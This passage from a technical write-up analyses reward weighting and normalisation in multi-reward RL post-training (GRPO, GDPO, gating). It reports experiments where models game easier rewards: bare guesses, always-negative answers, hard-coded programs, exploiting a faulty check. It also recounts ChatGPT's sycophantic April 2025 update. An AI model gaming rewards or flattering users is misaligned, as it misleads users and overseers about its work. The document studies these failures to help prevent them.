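The standard deviation of 0.433w is the population version, which divides by eight. The sample version divides by seven and gives slightly smaller advantages. The two well-formatted responses get an advantage of 0.75w/0.433w, or 1.73. The weight w cancels, so the advantage is the same whether w is 0.1 or 0.5.

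Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. If K of n responses earn the higher of two rewards, each of those K gets an advantage of √[(n − K)/K], however far apart the two rewards are. They point out that, as a result, no single weight on an auxiliary reward is safe across a set of questions that includes hard ones.

The weight matters again as soon as one response is correct. Suppose one of the eight responses earns 1 for a correct answer in the wrong format, two earn w for format alone and five earn nothing. The two well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of −0.15 at w = 0.1 and +0.71 at w = 0.5. So the written weight has its intended effect on questions the model sometimes answers correctly, but no effect on questions it always gets wrong.

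### Leaving out the division

One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In the group with no correct answers, the two well-formatted responses would then each get an advantage of 0.075 at w = 0.1 and 0.375 at w = 0.5, so the advantage stays proportional to the weight.

Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model. The table gives its average accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, and the share of its responses in the correct format. Each result for a trained model is the average of five runs.

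| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to choose tools about as well as before but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The reward scales suggest another explanation, because correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. When all the responses to a question were equally correct, GRPO's division scaled up the differences in format to match the differences in correctness on other questions. Without it, the format differences stayed comparatively small. If so, GRPO's distortion had been helping the model learn the format, and the format reward needed more weight once the division was removed.

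### Normalising each reward separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) changes the order of the steps. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the group standard deviation for each reward separately. It then multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. Finally, it normalises these sums across the batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

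If one of two responses earns both rewards and the other earns neither, their advantages before the batch step are now +1.41 and −1.41. If the responses differ on only one reward, the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. The table compares the advantage each method gives to a response with the right format and the wrong answer in the two groups of eight described above.

| Method | None correct, w = 0.1 | None correct, w = 0.5 | One correct, w = 0.1 | One correct, w = 0.5 |
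|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.15 | 0.71 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.17 | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.49 |

Under GDPO, when no response is correct, the correctness reward contributes nothing and the format reward contributes 1.73w. The batch step divides every question's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't remove the weight w unless correctness is constant within every group in the batch. In that case, it cancels w just as GRPO does.

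*GDPO* slightly overstates how much information its method keeps. In its example, three responses each have a total reward of 1, two from the first reward and one from the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper claims that GDPO would not. But the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so with equal weights each response's advantage is still zero.

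On the leaderboard, GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 points of accuracy with the smaller model and 1.7 with the larger one. With the larger model, the share of responses in the correct format barely differed (82.2 per cent against 81.6). A separate group, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, and GDPO scored 79.3 per cent against GRPO's 78.0 on one part of the leaderboard and 67.1 against 64.8 on another. GDPO led by 0.6 to 2 points on writing database queries and by less than 0.3 points on following instructions. The advantage is consistent but small, and on some of these tasks it is within the variation between runs. Separate normalisation also doesn't prevent a model from abandoning correctness for an easier reward, as the next section shows.

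### What the weights mean afterwards

GDPO measures each reward in units of its standard deviation among the responses to the same question. With equal weights, one standard deviation of correctness therefore counts as much as one standard deviation of format. Multiplying every correctness reward by ten changes nothing, because the standard deviation also grows tenfold.

The drawback is that the weights no longer set how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of the other. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect divides each raw reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation among the responses to the question. Suppose both written weights are 1, and correctness has a standard deviation of 2 and format one of 0.5. A point of format then counts as much as four points of correctness. If a response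 gains one format point but loses three points of correctness, its plain total falls by 2, while its GDPO advantage rises by 1/0.5 − 3/2, or 0.5.

For rewards that are either 0 or 1, the effect is usually mild. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four responses per question, the standard deviation of such a reward is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero. But a designer who has worked out, for instance, that a crash should be penalised as much as 500 hard stops can't rely on GDPO to preserve that ratio.

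The case for separate normalisation is stronger when the raw scales are arbitrary. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*, 2026) trained models on maths problems without using the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's seven responses to a problem gave the same final answer, with a small bonus for format. The other measured how confident the model was in each word it wrote. The first is a proportion between 0 and 1, but the scale of the second depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, so we can infer little about their relative influence from a weight of 0.5 on each.

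When the trainer added the confidence and agreement rewards and then normalised the sum, the confidence reward contributed 10 to 20 times as much as the agreement reward to the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. The ratio comes from the spread of the raw rewards. If one reward varies by 0.1 and the other by 1.5, the second has 15 times the influence at equal weights. When the trainer normalised each reward separately, the two contributions were of the same order of magnitude, and the agreement reward's was slightly larger.

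Accuracy was higher when the trainer normalised each reward separately. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 73.0 per cent on the school maths problems of GSM8K and scored 67.2 per cent at step 280. When the trainer combined the rewards before normalising them, the model peaked at 69.4 per cent and had fallen to 46.5 per cent by the same step. Both runs used a penalty that limits changes to a small fraction of the tokens. Without that penalty, even the separately normalised model's accuracy fell to about 1 per cent by step 260. Neither reward checked the answer, so balancing them could not by itself keep the model correct.

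### When nearly every response earns the reward

A reward that every response earns has no effect under GRPO or GDPO. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) prove this for GRPO in *Goldilocks RL*. Once the format reward is constant, it adds the same amount to every response's total, so the advantages equal those from the correctness reward alone, whatever the format reward's weight.

The effective weight of a format reward therefore changes during training even if its coefficient is fixed. If each of eight responses independently has the right format with probability p, they all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.5 this happens in under 1 per cent of groups, so format affects almost every update. At p = 0.98 it happens in 85 per cent. Designers often want this, because the format reward has little effect once the model has learned the format but regains its influence if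 the model starts to forget it.

In the other 15 per cent of groups, though, the format reward returns at full strength. With separate normalisation, a single badly formatted response among eight gets −2.65 for format, which may outweigh whatever it gets for correctness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, argue that such a nearly satisfied reward still takes up too much of the update. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalises each reward separately as GDPO does, then multiplies its weight by

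(1 − s)^γ

Here s is the reward's average over the batch, as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly the method discounts rewards close to their maximum.

Suppose format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, with equal written weights. At γ = 1 the weights become 0.05 and 0.6, so correctness counts twelve times as much as format. A response with weighted advantages of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness totals +1 under GDPO, which reinforces it. SA-MRPO gives it 0.05 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.225 and discourages it. According to a formula in the paper, the sign changes at γ = ln 3/ln 12, about 0.44.

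On maths problems, with extra rewards for short responses and in some runs for format, SA-MRPO gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run. Another adaptive scheme, SAW, bases the weights on how much each reward varies. When Zhai and colleagues added it to GDPO for database queries, average accuracy fell from 67.3 to 65.9 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model but rose from 71.6 to 72.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model.

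Wang and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of their method, SA-MRPO. It doesn't guarantee that the model will keep what it has already learned, and a reward may be unable to reach its maximum. If a faulty checker rejects 30 per cent of well-formatted responses, for example, the format reward can't average more than about 0.7. SA-MRPO would then keep giving it weight even after training could no longer raise it.

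Choosing different questions also changes the effective weight. Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second model to pick questions that the main model gets right about half the time, because its results should vary on those. They designed this to save computation, and with a 7-billion-parameter model the method reached GRPO's final accuracy in about half as many steps. In a run with a format reward, this selection should also give correctness more influence, because fewer groups would contain answers that differ only in format.

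### Rewards that rise and fall together

Separate normalisation treats each reward as if it carried separate information. Olaleye and colleagues trained a tool-calling model on up to four rewards: accuracy, format, length and structure. They gated the last three, so a response earned them only if its accuracy score was positive. Gating makes the rewards rise and fall together, and a weighted sum counts what they share once per reward.

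With two rewards and weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for format, their figures imply an average correlation of about 0.65. They split the rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, and calculated the weight that the sum gives to each component. At that correlation the weights come out at about 1.11 and 0.82. Format then counts for 73 per cent as much as accuracy, although the designer wrote 50. With three and four rewards the effective weights were further from the written ones. (These figures come from correlations across whole batches. GDPO normalises within each question's group, where the correlations may differ.)

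Their remedy, WAS-PO, applies the written weights directly to the uncorrelated components. It reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by nearly 4 per cent on average. But on new questions its accuracy was slightly lower than GDPO's with three rewards, and 3 percentage points lower with four. With two rewards, it had a lower reward than GDPO even in training. Olaleye and colleagues report these results and add that WAS-PO also normalises across the batch instead of within each group, so the comparison tests two changes at once.

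Removing the overlap can also turn a reward against itself. With two rewards weighted a and b, WAS-PO gives the lighter one a negative weight whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab/(a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this limit is 0.55. In a maths experiment with those weights, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and the weights became 2.94 on the normalised correctness reward and −2.01 on the normalised format reward. Training then favoured correct answers in the wrong format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

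Whether double counting is an error depends on what the designer intended. A designer who values a correct call at 1 and a well-formatted one at 0.5 should give 1.5 to a call that is both, however often the two occur together. Correcting for it makes sense only if the designer wants the 0.5 to apply to whatever format adds beyond accuracy.

### One advantage for every token

GRPO and the other methods so far give every token in a response the same advantage. If a tool call has the right arguments but the response lacks a marker at the start, the format penalty applies as strongly to the arguments as to the place where the marker should be. The format reward therefore influences every token equally, although the format check covers only a few.

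Zhai and colleagues concentrate each reward on the tokens that determine it. Their method, MRTPO, feeds a finished response back through the model twice for each reward, once with the information the reward's checker used and once without it. For a database query, that information might be the error message. In one example, the query referred to a table named "telefone" when the real table was "phone". Adding the error message changed the model's predictions mainly at that word, so most of the penalty went there.

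A token's share of a reward's advantage is

(1 − b) + b × (its relevance / average relevance in the response)

where b sets how much of the advantage follows relevance. With b = 0.5, a token three times as relevant as the average gets twice the usual advantage, and an irrelevant one gets half. The shares average 1, so each reward keeps the same total influence on the response.

On database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6 per cent against GDPO's 67.3 with the smaller model, and 73.2 against 71.6 with the larger model. On instructions, it led by about 1 point. In tool calling with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led by 0.8 and 1.6 points on the two parts of the leaderboard, which is within the spread between runs. The extra passes through the model use more computation but require no new responses.

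### What to log

A designer can see almost none of this from the total reward alone, and should log each reward's average and its standard deviation within groups. It also helps to count the groups in which each reward varies, and those in which only the auxiliary reward varies, since the written weight has no effect in the latter under GRPO. A designer using GDPO should also log the correlation between rewards within groups, which Olaleye and colleagues did not record for GDPO.

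Joarder and colleagues measured influence more directly, with a test that needs little enough compute to run at every update. They split the training loss into one part for each reward and calculated how strongly each part pushed on the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. They didn't trace the effect back through the network to the parameters, but both parts pass through the same network, so the ratio between them should be roughly the same there. The test measures the size of each push but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the two rewards conflict.

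A designer can check which kinds of response training encourages by sorting responses by outcome (correct and well formatted, correct only, well formatted only, neither) and logging the average advantage of each kind. Take the groups of eight from earlier, with a weight of 0.1 on format, and suppose that a quarter of the groups contain no correct answer and the rest contain one. Under GRPO, well-formatted wrong answers get an advantage of 1.73 in groups with no correct answer and −0.15 in the others, an average of +0.32. This average is positive whenever more than about 8 per cent of groups have no correct answer. Under GDPO, the average for the same mixture of groups is −0.11, so with the same format weight, GRPO encourages well-formatted wrong answers and GDPO discourages them.

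## Correctness and brevity rewards: when the easier one wins

A model can usually learn the right format without giving up correctness, but the quickest way to be brief is to skip the working and guess. Li and colleagues trained language models on a correctness reward plus a second reward that was easier to earn, and in most of their runs the model largely gave up correctness. For example, when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens.

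### A sure reward and an uncertain one

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem in which the learner chooses once from three actions. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, the hard action can earn the primary reward (here, correctness), and the third earns nothing.

The problem has two parameters. Compatibility, c, is the probability that a response earns both rewards, and is the same for either action. The primary success rate, p, is the probability that the hard action earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the easy action is always brief and is correct 10 per cent of the time. The hard action is both brief and correct 10 per cent of the time, correct but long 45 per cent of the time, and earns neither reward in the remaining 45 per cent.

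Give the primary reward a weight of 1 and the auxiliary reward a weight of w. The expected rewards are

easy action: w + c

hard action: c(1 + w) + (1 − c)p

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 − c)(p − w), so the hard action is better only if w is below p. If both rewards have weights, the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight must be below p.

The threshold weight equals the hard action's primary success rate. Compatibility changes the size of the difference between the two actions but not which is better. If the hard action succeeds half the time, the auxiliary reward can have up to half the weight of correctness before the easy action becomes better. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, the limit is 0.05. Equal weights favour the easy action whenever the hard one can fail.

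Choosing the easy action is reward hacking if the designer cares only about correctness, or values it enough more than brevity that the hard action would be better. But a designer who truly values a brief answer as much as a correct one should prefer the easy action, because it never fails to be brief.

### Training from any starting point

The condition on w shows which action is best, but not whether a learner will settle on it. Li and colleagues prove that it will if the two rewards are treated equally. Their theorem covers any way of combining the rewards that gives the same total when they are swapped and a higher total for one success than for none. If c and p are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually drives the probability of the easy action to 1, whatever the starting probabilities.

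In one simulation, with p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the learner began by choosing the hard action 45 per cent of the time, the easy action 5 per cent and the useless action 50 per cent. At first it chose the hard action more often, because that action was already common and did far better than the useless one. Once the useless action had almost disappeared, the main alternative was the easy action, which never failed, so the hard action's occasional failures put it at a disadvantage. After about 10,000 updates, the learner was choosing the easy action more than 99 per cent of the time. If the designer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the learner's final true reward was 0.19, compared with 0.83 for always choosing the hard action.

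The theorem describes average updates over unlimited training. From another starting point, with p = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the takeover needed about a million updates, so a real run could end long before the takeover happens.

Li and colleagues simulated GRPO with unequal weights, using groups of eight responses and c = 0. The table gives the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the hard action still won.

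| Primary success rate | Limit from expected reward | GRPO, hard action common at the start | GRPO, easy action common at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

When the hard action usually succeeds, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight than the expected-reward condition allows. If seven responses earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.95, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. GRPO tolerates less on hard problems, because normalisation cancels the auxiliary weight in groups without a correct answer. At success rates of 0.2 or less, the easy action won from both starting points at every weight tested, down to 0.001.

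### A reward for short answers

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 updates, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The correctness reward was 1 for the right final answer. The brevity reward was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. Some problems had short correct solutions.

The main measure, pass@4, is the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts is right. The "separate normalisation" row refers to MO-GRPO, a method similar to GDPO. The gated method in the last row rewards brevity only when the answer is right.

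| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@4 | Share of single attempts correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 0.049 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.503 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.207 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 0.200 | 9 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 0.202 | 9 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 0.438 | 175 |

Nine tokens leave room for an answer but no working. Four attempts scored hardly better than one, so the models that collapsed probably gave the same guess nearly every time. They still scored higher than the untrained model, whose responses averaged close to the limit and were probably often cut off before the answer. A designer who compared a collapsed model only with the untrained one would see an improvement.

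The equal sum and the 0.9/0.1 mix produced the same behaviour, but apparently for different reasons. Under the equal sum, the guessing model averaged a reward of (0.207 + 1)/2, or about 0.60. The model trained on correctness alone would have averaged 0.35 under the same reward, because only 20 per cent of its responses were short. Guessing therefore scored higher under the reward as written, and the brevity weight was too high.

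Under the 0.9/0.1 mix, guessing earned 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, while the correctness-only model would have earned 0.47. The lower brevity weight made solving problems more rewarding than guessing, but training still ended at guessing. One likely reason is that only 5 per cent of the untrained model's attempts were correct, so many groups would have contained no correct answer, and the low weight would have had no effect in those groups.

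When a model always gives the same guess, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so it is hard for the model to recover. In another run, a rule lowered the brevity weight whenever more than half the responses were short. The weight reached zero within about 20 updates and training continued on correctness alone, but the model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. In the trailer-editing study, by contrast, the step reward began to fade before the outcome reward had fallen. Fading an auxiliary reward may therefore work only if it starts before the model has stopped producing the behaviour the designer wants.

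Low accuracy can also hide the collapse. On the same problems, Llama-3.2-3B reached only 20 per cent accuracy when trained on correctness alone and 17 per cent when trained on the equal sum. Those scores are similar, but the median response under the equal sum was 8 tokens long.

### A reward for negative answers

Li and colleagues also tested an auxiliary reward that, unlike brevity, nobody would want. It paid 1 whenever the final answer was negative, which imitates a fault in an automatic grader. The correct answer was negative in only about 5 per cent of problems, so this reward was almost incompatible with the correctness reward. Each cell gives pass@4, then the share of negative answers.

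| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481; 3.6% | 0.634; 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.026; 99.9% | 0.041; 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 negative | 0.040; 99.9% | 0.616; 4.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.033; 99.9% | 0.021; 100% |
| Gated | 0.494; 3.3% | 0.632; 4.1% |

The 0.9/0.1 mix was safe for the larger model but disastrous for the smaller one. The models' average success rates don't explain the difference. When trained on correctness alone, the two models answered 31 and 50 per cent of problems correctly in a single attempt, both well above the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight, which was about 0.11. But the smaller model presumably had more problems that it almost never solved, and the weighting has no effect on such problems.

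Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. A lower weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and only 2 or 3 per cent correct. They did not report results for weights below 0.1 in this test, so a run with a much smaller weight might have got through the 500 updates without collapsing.

The larger model's success with the 0.9/0.1 mix may also have been temporary. Under the equal sum, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, kept pace with correctness-only training for most of its run. Its accuracy then fell to 4 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the correctness-only model. In a shorter run, the equal sum would have looked harmless.

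### Programs that finish quickly

The same problem appeared when the models wrote programs. The correctness reward was 1 if a program passed every test. In the first experiment, the auxiliary reward was 1 if the program used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time, and some correct programs were that fast. In the second, the limit was 3 milliseconds, and no correct program on the test problems met it. The table gives pass@4 on 185 new problems.

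| Training | Under 60 ms, 1.7B | Under 60 ms, 4B | Under 3 ms, 1.7B | Under 3 ms, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
| Gated | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Models trained on the equal sum wrote programs that printed a fixed answer without reading the input. With the 3-millisecond reward, over 90 per cent of their programs exited within the limit. In the 60-millisecond experiment, gating cut the larger model's average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds without lowering pass@4. In one case, the gated model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

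The equal sum looks less bad if only fast programs are useful. In the 60-millisecond experiment, 20.1 per cent of the larger model's programs were correct and faster than a human-written solution when it was trained on the equal sum, compared with 16.4 per cent when it was trained on correctness alone. Gating did slightly better than the equal sum, at 21.5 per cent, and solved many more problems.

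### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). The reward that controls the gate is the anchor. With correctness C as the anchor and brevity B as the auxiliary reward, each 0 or 1, the combined reward is

C × (1 + λB)/(1 + λ)

The main experiments used λ = 1. A wrong answer then earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. If there are several auxiliary rewards, each has its own λ.

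In the simplified problem, the easy action now earns c on average and the hard action earns c + (1 − c)p/(1 + λ), so the hard action is better as long as it sometimes succeeds on its own. Li and colleagues prove that, in that case, GRPO's average updates lead to the hard action from any starting point and for any positive λ. This can take a very long time if the hard action rarely succeeds. One simulation with p = 0.1 and c = 0.95 needed 1.2 million updates.

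The proof depends on the assumption that both actions earn the two rewards together equally often. That is doubtful for brevity, since a model that tries to be brief will presumably produce more short correct answers than one that writes out everything. Suppose a model is right with probability q when it answers briefly and r when it answers at length. The gated rewards are q and r/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the brief answer earns more whenever it is right more than half as often as the long one. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with full working would therefore earn more by answering briefly, even if it were then right only 45 per cent of the time.

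Gating stops the model from earning anything for a short wrong answer, but the designer still has to set the weight λ, which determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for brevity. With λ = 0.1, a brief answer is worth choosing only if it is right at least 91 per cent as often as a long one.

Some of the results fit this calculation. With gating, Qwen3-4B's correct attempts fell from 50 to 44 per cent of the total, and its short, wrong attempts rose from 8 to 37 per cent, even though these earned no reward. The model can't predict which attempts will be correct, so training it to shorten correct answers seems to have shortened wrong ones too.

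On two Llama models with a 128-token target, accuracy fell from 77 per cent with correctness-only training to 66 and 63 per cent with gating. The rule that automatically adjusts the brevity weight had failed on Qwen3-4B but kept accuracy above 60 per cent on both Llama models, so gating had a much smaller advantage on Llama than on Qwen.

At very high values of λ, a long correct answer receives almost no reward, and the rule approaches one that rewards only answers that are both short and correct. Li and colleagues tested that limiting rule on Qwen3-4B, and the model collapsed to nine-token guesses, as it had under the other rules. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, values of λ from 0.25 to 4 avoided collapse and gave accuracies of 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for correctness alone. The workable range looks wide, but the theorem's guarantee that any positive value works does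 not hold in real training.

### Choosing which reward to trust

TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 updates. It then measures how improbable each copy's responses are under the original model, averaged over tokens, and picks the reward whose copy scores lowest. The reasoning is that the original model very rarely uses a shortcut such as always giving a negative answer, so a copy that learns one will score high.

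The copy of Qwen3-4B trained on brevity moved 4.18 units per token, and the copy trained on correctness moved 1.01. Correctness moved the model least in every comparison, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. The change has to be measured on text written by the trained copies. When Li and colleagues measured it on the original model's text, the brevity copy seemed to have moved less than the correctness copy, because the original model hardly ever wrote bare guesses.

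Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a reward is sound. If the original model already earned a format reward on every response, the copy trained on that reward wouldn't change, and TAG would choose format as the anchor. A designer who already knows that correctness defines success can name it as the anchor, which also avoids the extra training runs.

### When the correctness check is wrong

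Gating relies entirely on the anchor, which can be wrong. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table in the prompt, and give the resulting 12-digit answer. The automatic check covered only the last pair, so a response with that pair right and others wrong earned the same reward as a correct one.

Adding a gated brevity reward would probably make this worse. A model could pass the check by working out the last pair and filling in the rest at random, which would let it skip most of the working. At λ = 1, its short wrong answer would receive a reward of 1, while a long correct answer would receive 0.5. The gate would be working as designed, but the reward would encourage the model to exploit the faulty check.

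The results may also not extend to other settings. All the auxiliary rewards in these experiments were simple artificial tests, such as a token limit. A high clarity score from a judge model might be harder to get without solving the problem, so the learner might be less likely to pursue it at the expense of correctness. The theory also treats a response as one choice, whereas an agent that works over many turns can collect rewards along the way.

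Gating also needs one reward that clearly takes priority. A medical assistant, for example, should give accurate answers and protect patients' records. If accuracy controls the gate, a wrong answer that reveals a record gets the same zero reward as a wrong answer that doesn't. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary rewards to future work.

### A practitioner's experience with the same methods

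*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes similar trouble with a model trained to answer questions by searching. The book is Verma's account of his own training runs on small numbers of GPUs. Its main agent had about 4 billion parameters.

Verma's reward was the sum of five parts. The first, F1, scored from 0 to 1 how closely the answer's words matched the correct answer. The second rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls. The training score reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, but the share of test answers that matched exactly had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. The run collapsed at about step 1,300, and doubling the limit on response length did not prevent another collapse.

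Verma then multiplied the four behavioural parts by a gate that depends on F1. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when the answer is fully right. Unlike TAG with a pass-or-fail check, it gives some credit for good behaviour when an answer is partly right. He warns that if nearly every answer scores zero, the gate stays at 0 for those answers and the model learns nothing from the behavioural rewards. In that case, he advises training on good examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

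GRPO uses the reward only as a number and never differentiates it. Any benefit from a smooth gate must therefore come from the partial credit and not, as he also argues, from keeping the reward differentiable. Awkwardly, the gate also cancels the search penalty for completely wrong answers, which earn zero whether the agent made one search or twenty.

The book's evidence for gating is weaker than its account of the collapse suggests. In a later comparison, training with the ungated sum did not collapse but performed worse, and Verma concludes that gating improves training but does not determine whether it collapses. Training on F1 alone collapsed, with many needless searches, whereas correctness-only training was stable in the maths and programming experiments. Verma's two evaluations of his best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. He has not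 explained the difference, which is larger than the fall in exact matches that he attributes to the summed reward.

Separate normalisation failed in all four versions that Verma tried. He called his method GDPO, but it differs from the method Liu and colleagues introduced under that name. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory at about step 213, so these runs are weak evidence about separate normalisation in general. Verma blames the failures on correlated rewards whose updates partly cancelled. That could happen between the reward for support from sources and the search penalty, because better-supported answers may need more searches. But two rewards that rise together would normally push the model in the same direction.

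The controlled comparisons by Li and colleagues are better evidence on this point. Separate normalisation let the easier reward dominate in both the maths and programming tests, on both Qwen models. Separate normalisation had helped in the tool-calling experiments, where a model could satisfy the format check and still make the right call.

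## ChatGPT's added reward signals: sycophancy and goblins

The researchers in the brevity experiments knew every weight and could rerun training with a different one. Two cases from OpenAI's ChatGPT are harder to analyse, because the company has published much less about its rewards. In April 2025, an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on user feedback. A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "nerdy" tone.

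### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. It uses several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

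OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

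On 2 May, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A threshold can produce this pattern. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.2 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.08. The honest reply still leads by 0.12 with one change and by 0.04 with two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04. Testing each change by itself would not have revealed the problem.

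### Why the tests missed it

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to some users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

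The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were among its measures. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery would have looked like an improvement.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four employees told them that users preferred a version of ChatGPT that the company called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

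The data on how often users came back each day cast doubt on one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on it too.

### What OpenAI's explanation leaves open

OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, define the primary signal or report an ablation, such as results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. The weight the engineers set for it may have been too high, normalisation may have made its effective weight higher than they intended, or the other changes may have mattered more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to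 exchanges that users liked. This conclusion is firmer than the company's public one, but it also comes without figures.

The earlier version was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version among those updates. OpenAI had also said it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the April reward may have added to an existing influence.

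Sycophancy may begin before a model receives any reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in models that have only learned to predict text. However, a later test on OpenAI's models of this kind did not reproduce the finding.

### Raising the weight on users' approval

An experiment at Meta came closer to the missing ablation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a response with a heart. Users do this for about one message in 1,000. They trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Real users tried each version on at least a million prompts.

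| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
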